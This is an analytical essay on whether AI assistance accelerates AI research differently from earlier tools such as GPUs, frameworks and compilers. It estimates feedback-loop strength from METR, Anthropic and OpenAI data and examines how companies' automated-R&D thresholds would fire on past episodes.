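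The microscope is the most relevant comparison, but Baily and colleagues may overestimate its effect. They write that inventions of this type produce a sustained increase in productivity growth by making research cheaper. If ideas get harder to find, however, a microscope that never improves speeds up progress only for a while, as a better compiler does. Their classification also has no separate type for a microscope that its makers use mainly to build better microscopes, which is how an AI laboratory uses its own assistant.

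### Five claimed differences

People who think AI assistance is new in kind usually point to features in this table. Most of these features were already present in some earlier tool.

| Feature | GPUs | Deep-learning frameworks | Cloud computing | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces research labour | Very little | Yes, in programming and deriving formulas | Some, in running machines | Yes, in a growing range of work |
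| People can copy it | No | Yes, almost free | No | Yes, but each running copy needs chips |
| Covers many tasks | Only computation that can run in parallel | Only building and training networks | Most computing, but little thinking | Much of the work done in code or text |
| Improves with each release | Yes, a great deal | Yes, mostly in convenience | Yes, as hardware improves | Yes, partly through the research it assists |
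| Could let people drop out | No | No | No | Perhaps, but not yet |

Earlier tools also replaced labour. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand, and compilers automated that work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It says some observers see AI tools as comparable to modern programming languages, or to using spreadsheets instead of paper.

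Earlier tools each took over a fixed step and left people more time for judgement. AI systems have begun to do some of the judging as well. AI companies now use language models on a huge scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that people would once have had to do. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. This is still a difference of degree, but it matters because the limit on the overall speedup in Benjamin Jones's model rises steeply as machines take over more human tasks.

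The clearest difference may be that AI models can be copied. Raising and educating a researcher takes decades, but a laboratory can start another copy of a model in moments. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball (2026), who writes about AI policy, expects each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. He adds that these workers would not sleep and would get more capable every month.

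Software frameworks are even easier to copy than AI assistants, since a million people can install one without using any extra chips until they train something. A running AI assistant always uses computing that the laboratory could have spent on experiments. Lambert argues in Interconnects that agents based on similar models also draw on the same range of solutions, so each additional agent contributes less. He thinks human direction is limited too. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. For these reasons, 100,000 copies of an AI assistant would add less to a laboratory than 100,000 new colleagues.

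AI assistants have more *breadth* than earlier tools such as AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings. AutoML was also AI that improved AI, and many people were excited about it during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but he says it never changed his job. It could search among options that someone had already defined, but it couldn't write the training code, find out why a run had crashed, or summarise the results. Current assistants can help with all three tasks. Lambert expects them to do more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers soon. Electricity and computers were broad too, so breadth is again a matter of degree.

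AI assistants and GPUs both improve with each release, but for different reasons. AI researchers used GPUs and helped pay for better ones, but chip engineers designed them. An AI laboratory's own research directly produces its next assistant. Compilers and chip-design software also help produce their successors, so this feature isn't unique to AI assistants either.

AI assistants save scarce labour, and the labour they save goes into making better assistants. This combination seems to be new. Frameworks saved researchers a lot of labour, but a researcher who used one to train a better image classifier did not get a better framework. Chip-design software helped produce its own successor, but Yudkowsky guesses that it did little to relieve the shortage of engineering ideas. Each feature of AI assistants differs only in degree from what earlier tools offered, but together they could make the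 feedback loop much stronger, because the loop's strength is a product of several factors and stays small if any one of them is small.

*People dropping out* is the only feature in the table that no earlier tool had to any degree. A compiler can rebuild itself without supervision, but people still decide what to improve. If AI systems could set the goals, run the experiments and judge the results, human working speed would no longer limit research, and laboratories would be much closer to Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips.

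AI would most clearly differ in kind from earlier tools if it could do research without people, but a laboratory with a labour speedup of 1.5x or 2x has not reached that point. By Amdahl's law, a 2x speedup on the same mix of work means that people still spend at least half as long on a project as they did before. They remain just as necessary even if some of that time goes into supervising AI.

There are some early signs in narrow areas that AI assistance differs in kind from earlier tools. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, the weaker model's own performance, to 100%, the stronger model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own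 experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Favaro and Clark also tested judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asking several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This is a low standard, because the researcher had made a poor choice in every case. In a second set of cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement seems to be improving, but a laboratory that relied on it would still lose many of its researchers'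 good decisions.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles a self-compiling compiler in some ways and a researcher in others. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models generate changes to the program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

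Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs one operation on a chip. The kernel performed matrix multiplications during the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The new version was 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which is consistent with the kernel accounting for about a twentieth of the training time. AI had therefore improved the process that produces its own next version.

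It was also very weak. Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient every year. At that rate, a 1% saving in computing equals less than three days of ordinary progress. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

A compiler gains nothing from applying the same optimisation to itself a second time, and the same would be true of AlphaEvolve if it could improve only this one kernel. But AlphaEvolve also devises the changes it applies, and people can use it on any other program whose results a computer can score. How far it differs from a compiler depends on how many such programs there are and on how much of AI research people can turn into an automatic score, which they still have to do themselves.

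### The case for continuity and the case for compounding

Karpathy argues for continuity on the grounds that growth showed no visible break when earlier tools took over human work. He does not dismiss automated research, and has himself released *autoresearch*, a program that lets AI agents run small training experiments on their own.

However, a smooth curve doesn't show what kept it smooth. Moore's law held steady only because companies kept adding researchers. If AI is now doing the work that extra researchers would have done, the trend depends on AI continuing to improve, whereas it did not depend on improvements in earlier tools such as text editors.

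In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but that it spreads slowly and people can stay in control of it. Toner and colleagues adapt two of Kapoor's diagrams to AI research. In one, AI takes over coding and experiments but can't devise research programmes or run data centres, so those tasks limit how fast research advances. In the other, which they call the "expanding pie", people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do. The same pattern would explain why programmers still had work after compilers took over writing machine code.

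Others expect AI to handle the new tasks as well. Toner and colleagues describe a model in which AI at first makes research only about 20% more productive. Better AI then handles harder tasks, the boost grows to 10x and later 100x, and progress becomes so fast that each bottleneck is short-lived. An early 20% gain is therefore consistent with both this model and Kapoor's. The workshop also considered a scenario in which AI takes over more and more of the work, but progress still levels off because each discovery requires so much computing or other input.

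Lambert's strongest argument is that an agent can lower a model's test loss, a single measure of its prediction errors, without necessarily making the model more useful to people. The best researchers balance many measures at once and make many ideas work together. He thinks AI will make the industry much better at improving its current approaches but may not help it find new ones. He also doubts that laboratories will let AI decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

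Favaro and Clark argue in *When AI builds itself* that progress depends less on major new ideas than people suppose. Such ideas, like the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most of the progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks, and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must have brilliant ideas before it can speed up research, but it doesn't answer the objection that small improvements also get harder to find. Their conclusion that the acceleration compounds requires better assistants to keep adding to the pace of research. The fact that people can each direct more work shows only that present assistants have added to it.

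Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 investigate new ones. If there are plenty of easy gains that nobody has had time to look for, ten times as many researchers might find ten times as much, making the laboratory's algorithms 40 times as efficient in a year instead of four times. Ball considers this unlikely, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the gains worth having. He also considers yearly gains of 8x, which he calls doubling the rate of improvement, and 4.8x, which he calls speeding it up by 20%.

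Ball's three cases are more modest than they sound. Algorithmic efficiency currently improves 4x a year, so an 8x improvement takes a year and a half. A laboratory that achieved it in one year would have a progress speedup of 1.5x by the usual definition, not 2x. By the same calculation, the 4.8x case is a speedup of 1.13x, and even the extreme 40x case is a speedup of about 2.7x. Ball believes that automated research could change the field fundamentally, but two of his cases fall within the range that others describe as another gain from better tools.

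He and Lambert therefore disagree less about the near future than their language suggests. Both expect AI to do much of the engineering and to find many small improvements. They differ on how many improvements are left and on what a laboratory's 200 explorers might find with many AI assistants. Ball thinks it would be strange if the explorers gained nothing from the assistants.

New evidence may not resolve the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that each side at the workshop could explain away unwelcome results. When people who expected slow progress pointed out that leading models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI took over more tasks, those expecting fast progress saw a growing ability to automate the rest, while the others replied that those tasks had been unusually easy to define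 and check.

The work left to people may be better evidence of whether AI differs from earlier tools than the number of tasks AI has taken over. If researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that AI can't do, as programmers did after compilers, that would support the view that automation expands the work available to people. If AI learns each new kind of work soon after researchers discover it, the comparison with compilers will become hard to defend.

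## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the formula for loop strength and got a value below 1, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. In a METR note, two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. It is mainly useful for showing which facts the result depends on, and different plausible assumptions about those facts change the result a lot.

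### The 15% condition

The first factor in the formula is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They treat research effort as tripling too, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew a little over threefold. The return is therefore 1.

For the other two factors, they measure capability in ECI points. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), which simplifies the algebra. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling training compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

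Nobody has measured the remaining factor, which is how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. With a return of 1, it would have to be about 15% for the loop strength to reach 1. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

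One estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, and when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research productivity rose fourfold in between, as Anthropic's staff poll might suggest, each point added about 9%, since 9% growth compounded 16 times is about a fourfold increase. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

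### How much of the 4x counts

Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and chose it to show that even a generous figure falls short. The calculation also combines figures for two different models. Anthropic's staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead.

A bigger problem is that the 4x figure is closer to a labour speedup than to a gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, a 4x labour speedup multiplies research effort by only 1.59, or about 3% per point, and the loop strength falls to about 0.19. Redwood Research's lower guess for Anthropic is a labour speedup of 1.55x with an exponent of 0.55, which gives a loop strength of about 0.10.

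Older estimates of the trade-off between training compute and inference compute provide a check on the 9% that doesn't rely on a survey. They imply that making a model one ECI point better is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each one-point improvement adds only a tenth of that, or 1.5% to 3%, to its research effort. To meet the 15% condition, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI under the higher estimate, and all of it under the lower one. Even reaching 9% would take between 29% and 58% of the budget.

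AI companies don't publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is a reason to think 9% is too high. The check also has weaknesses. The trade-off estimates combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, and the method assumes that companies already run as much AI as is worth paying for. A company still learning to use agents may get more from them than its spending suggests.

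### Why a 2x gain can fall on either side

The average over 16 points could also hide a steep rise. If the first ten points added nothing to research effort and the last six produced the whole 4x, each of those six would have added about 26%, for a loop strength of 1.5, even though the average is still 0.56. If the 4x is only a labour speedup with a one-third share, the loop strength for the last six points is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be growing, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

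By the same arithmetic, the strength of the feedback loop depends on both the size of a speedup and how much the models had to improve to produce it. The table gives the loop strength for three gains in research effort, depending on how many ECI points of improvement produced them.

| Gain in research effort | Over 2 points | Over 4.5 points | Over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
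| 2x | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 4x | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.56 |

A doubling of research effort therefore meets the condition only if it comes with a gain of fewer than about 4.5 points. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, gives Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months. These figures imply about 15 points a year, so 4.5 points is a little under four months of progress. A laboratory would have a self-sustaining feedback loop, at least for the moment, if its research effort doubled over three months of ordinary model improvement, but not if the doubling took a year.

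If only the labour speedup has doubled, the requirement is stricter. With a one-third share, a 2x labour speedup would have to arrive within 1.5 points, or about five weeks.

### Uncertain inputs and algorithms that need scale

The return to research is as uncertain as the survey figure. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year covers only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5x and 10x a year for the whole training process. At 10x, with research inputs still tripling, the return is 2.1 and the loop strength rises from 0.56 to 1.18, so the loop would grow instead of dying away. But if the 4x is treated as a labour speedup, the loop strength is only 0.39 even at 10x.

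The 10x estimate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, models should gain about 17 ECI points a year, which is close to the observed pace. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold instead, they should gain about 25. The higher estimate could still be right if training compute has grown much more slowly than 4.5-fold a year since 2024, but there is too little public data on recent models to tell.

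Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run large numbers of coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the estimated return unless algorithms improve faster to match. Cunningham and colleagues left their figure at threefold because they don't know how much companies spend on each input.

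OpenAI's number is hard to interpret because the company did not give the starting level. A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the total, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it greatly. The number also measures the resources OpenAI puts into AI help rather than what the help achieves. Research chips are scarce, so the company presumably expects a good return from using them this way, but that is only indirect evidence of how strong the feedback is.

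Another difficulty is that some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5x a year at the largest scale and only 1.5x at small scale. This matters because self-sustaining acceleration is defined with computing held fixed, and the calibration assumes better algorithms can fully substitute for more computing.

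In an extreme case, better algorithms could add nothing to a model's capability without more computing power. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 100 units of each can train a model with a capability of 10,000. If its AI researchers double algorithmic efficiency to 200, capability stays at 10,000, because the smaller number is still 100. Capability rises only when the company also gets more chips, however many better algorithms its AI researchers find.

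However, this history might not apply to a company whose computing power was actually fixed. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they got more chips each year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university groups already do, and AI researchers could do the same.

### What AI companies count

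In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a more direct measure of how much research its models do. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Naam points out that in the same chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks and completes none entirely on its own.

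The index rose quickly, but it can't be converted into an estimate of the feedback loop's strength. It measures the share of work in each category, not how much the work matters or how much faster it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and Claude helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a labour speedup of only 1.35x. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with other work, or lower because people spend time supervising the work it leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

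The index also doesn't measure whether Claude would find more improvements if Anthropic ran more copies of it. METR tested something close to this with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed.

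This suggests that agents find the easy gains and then stall, in which case buying more inference adds little to research effort. The evidence is thin, because the agents' curve comes from a single run and the human cost from interviews with contributors. The task was also small and already heavily optimised, so agents may do better on tasks that people have worked on less.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

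In his September 2026 essay, Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used here, where a loop sustains itself at 1, that puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the calibration's result when the 4x counts only as labour.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models complete real research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from ECI scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach 80% on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He accepts that the tasks are different, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

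The success rate did not improve over seven months, even though models gained ECI points throughout. If none of those gains made AI better at research, the feedback would be close to zero. But the rate may have stayed flat because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and gave better models vaguer or more awkward work that would still take a person 15 minutes. OpenAI's measure also counts every corrected task as a failure, even if the assistant saved a great deal of time, so it is a better guide to how close AI is to working alone than to how much it speeds people up.

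Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns, so each increase in capability should accelerate research less than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar case, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the Noahpinion blog. They find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The return to research already accounts for diminishing returns, so they aren't a further reason to think the loop is weak.

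The same essay reports that Dwarkesh Patel expects a rapid change because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in about three years from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers to producing what OpenAI says is a solution to one of the field's most famous problems. He argues that in both fields a system can make progress by persistently trying an enormous number of promising ideas. Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman where a computer can check the answers, and that this already covers parts of mathematics and programming, but he and Patel disagree about how much of AI research can be checked this way. If Patel is right, the effect of each extra ECI point could jump in a way that averages over past models would not predict.

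### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR published evidence that AI progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic. Naam had seen no sign of a speedup when he wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. For the assessment, METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed its employees.

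The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the 95% range runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speedup could be from 1.3x to 3x.

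These figures give a second estimate of loop strength, based on results rather than self-reports. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it about 1.67 times as fast. A lasting speedup of that size implies a loop strength of 0.4. The same calculation for METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives roughly 0.2 to 0.5. If the loop began only in October 2025 and the speedup is still building, the central estimate would be a little over 0.5.

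Those values are below 1, but most are above Naam's. A loop of strength 0.1 to 0.2 would produce a lasting speedup of only 1.11x to 1.25x, which matches only the bottom of METR's range. Other cautious forecasts also fall below the middle of that range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

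But METR measured only about a year of faster progress, and a single jump in that year could look like a higher rate. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a one-off gain with Claude Mythos and no other change in the trend. He thinks the newer, unreleased models rule this out, and adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The case for a lasting change therefore relies on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

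The estimated speedup also depends on the choice of comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from every developer, and that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. Infobae notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. A narrow acceleration would show up first on those tasks.

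Some critics think computing explains more than METR allows. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since computing can drive much of the progress without being the reason it sped up. But METR's confident statement is only about training compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers far more compute for experiments, that could have accelerated their work without any help from AI. METR's only basis for distinguishing that effect from AI's help is a guess of 80%.

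Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI contributes.

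The report also includes informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled over those months, the loop would be close to meeting the 4.5-point condition. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and a doubling of labour with a one-third share would put the feedback strength nearer to a third. Anthropic's models were also improving faster than the 15 points a year assumed above, which lowers the strength further.

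Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. The absence of an obstacle would let the loop continue at its present strength but would not raise that strength above 1. To exceed 1, each new model would have to help researchers much more than the last one did.

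Most surveys and trials compare AI with no AI, but Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that directly measures how much extra capability raises research productivity. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams and leave the others with the previous one for a month or two. If the new model scored three ECI points more, the teams using it would have to get about 1.6 times as much research done as the others for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They would also need to keep their usual share of chips, since a team that could run its experiments sooner would look more productive whichever model it had.

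## What a threshold of 1.5x or 2x would detect

Several AI companies have published rules about what they will do if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. To write such a rule, a company has to choose not only a multiple but also which speedup to measure, which baseline to use, how long the speedup must last and which causes count. Depending on those choices, a 2x threshold could have been crossed in the early 2010s or could still be slightly out of reach.

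### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

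- Anthropic observes or expects the overall capabilities of AI to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling is a speedup in progress, which includes gains from bigger training runs. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain. A year at double that rate would bring two normal years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

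The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The policy doesn't specify how long the doubling must last.

Anthropic has revised this wording twice in 2026. The February version asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic 2026, record of changes). Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

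The July revision dealt with the case in which AI only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If AI doubles a pace that would otherwise have halved, models improve as fast as before, even though the AI-attributable speedup is 2x. If that speedup lasts, it implies a loop strength of one half. Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. That is a fair reason not to expect an explosion, but the threshold would then miss a fairly strong loop until the two effects no longer balanced. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

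The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold measures labour, and one extra engineer per researcher would roughly double the labour available. By the earlier formulas, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept as evidence either a superhuman AI researcher or a 5x speedup in progress, with a new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

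The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for models that people have used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A separate level covers models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

| Threshold | Speedup measured | Baseline | Duration | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration (July 2026) | 2x in overall progress | Expected pace without significant AI help, and fastest observed pace without it | Not fixed, and an expected doubling is enough | AI plausibly a substantial cause, with further acceleration likely |
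| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Labour worth one engineer per researcher | 2024 | Not fixed | The model's own effect |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | 5x in progress, if judged by speed | 2024 | Several months | The model's own effect |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster progress | Historical rates | Not fixed | The model must have contributed |

All four include some form of attribution. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that a laboratory's overall pace depends on its staff, tools and computing, so a threshold on pace alone could be crossed whenever any of them improved. Anthropic still treats overall pace as a useful first check, arguing that if progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it much. The case behind the July revision is an exception.

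### Running the thresholds on past episodes

One way to judge a threshold is to check when past progress would have crossed it. The thresholds here are 1.5x and 2x speedups in overall progress. Each has an *any-cause* version, which counts all acceleration, and an *AI-attributable* version, which counts only the part that AI caused.

After about 2010, when researchers were switching to GPUs, the computing used to train AI systems grew about 3.7 times as fast as before. Even if algorithms accounted for half of all progress and improved no faster than they used to, overall progress would have been about 2.4 times as fast. That would have exceeded both the 1.5x and 2x thresholds if they counted speedups from any cause, but not if they counted only speedups attributable to AI, because AI systems were not doing the research and contributed to further progress only through chip sales.

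The measured speedup in this episode also depends heavily on the length of the period. The switch from CPUs to GPUs added about 3 to 6 doublings of training compute, by the earlier rough calculation. Over four years, the old trend would have brought a little over two doublings, so the switch makes growth 2.3 to 3.7 times as fast. Over twelve years, it makes growth only 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Because a one-off gain looks smaller over a longer period, requiring a speedup to last is a partial test for feedback, even without a clause about causes.

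Nobody measured how much deep-learning frameworks sped up progress. Suppose they made programming five times as fast, which is Brooks's figure for high-level languages, and researchers spent 40% of their time programming. The researchers' labour speedup would have been 1.47x, just below the 1.5x threshold if that threshold applied to labour. A 2x labour speedup would have required them to spend more than 60% of their time programming. Progress would have sped up less than labour, and each laboratory's gain would have faded, so progress would probably not have reached either threshold.

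Frameworks complicate attribution, however, because they automated engineering work too. Anthropic's second condition refers to "the automation of research or engineering", which obviously means automation by AI but, read literally, also covers frameworks. If an AI assistant and a framework saved the same labour, and neither gain led to another, there would be little reason to treat the assistant as a warning. Only the third condition, that further acceleration seems likely, tests whether one gain leads to another.

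The most recent acceleration is in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year instead of about 8. That increase would have crossed a 1.5x threshold that counts acceleration from any cause, but fallen just short of a 2x one. A plausible cause unrelated to AI assistants is that developers began in 2024 to train models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Early in 2025, studies had still not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so assistants were probably speeding up research only slightly, if at all.

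| Episode | 1.5x, any cause | 2x, any cause | 1.5x or 2x, AI-attributable | Feedback from AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and growth in training compute after 2010 | Fires | Fires | Does not fire | None |
| Deep-learning frameworks | Probably does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire | None |
| Faster growth in the ECI after April 2024 | Fires | Narrowly misses | Does not fire | Weak at most |

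After the acceleration in 2024, models were already gaining 15 points a year, close to the 16 that would double the old baseline of 8. A company that kept that baseline could cross a 2x threshold with a further speedup of just 7%, even though most of the doubling had happened for other reasons. Anthropic's second baseline prevents this if it counts the pace after April 2024 as progress without significant AI help, because doubling that pace takes about 30 points a year. That assumption was reasonable for 2024, but it gets weaker with every later model, because AI has helped more with each one.

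An attribution clause therefore removes the false alarms in all three episodes. But these episodes are an easy test, because AI did little of the research in any of them. They can't show whether the clause would distinguish between a large one-off gain from AI and the start of a loop. That is the distinction people disagree about, and Anthropic had to consider it in April 2026.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

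With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began testing its models for acceleration. It built its own version of the ECI, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a single scale, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic then plotted its best models' scores over time, split the plot at a chosen date, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

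It split the plot at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on the split. A 1.5x threshold that counted speedups from any cause would have been crossed at all three splits, and a 2x threshold at only some of them.

The range is wide because a single strong model has a large effect on a trend line that covers a short period. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year and a new one scores 5 points above the trend. Over the previous two months, the gain is 7.5 points instead of the usual 2.5, so progress looks three times as fast. Over six months the ratio is 1.7, and over two years it is less than 1.2. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's trend lines also contain few models. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score uncertain. Anthropic also says that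 another reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the result.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish it because the advances are commercially sensitive. It admits that it can least support this part of its case in public.

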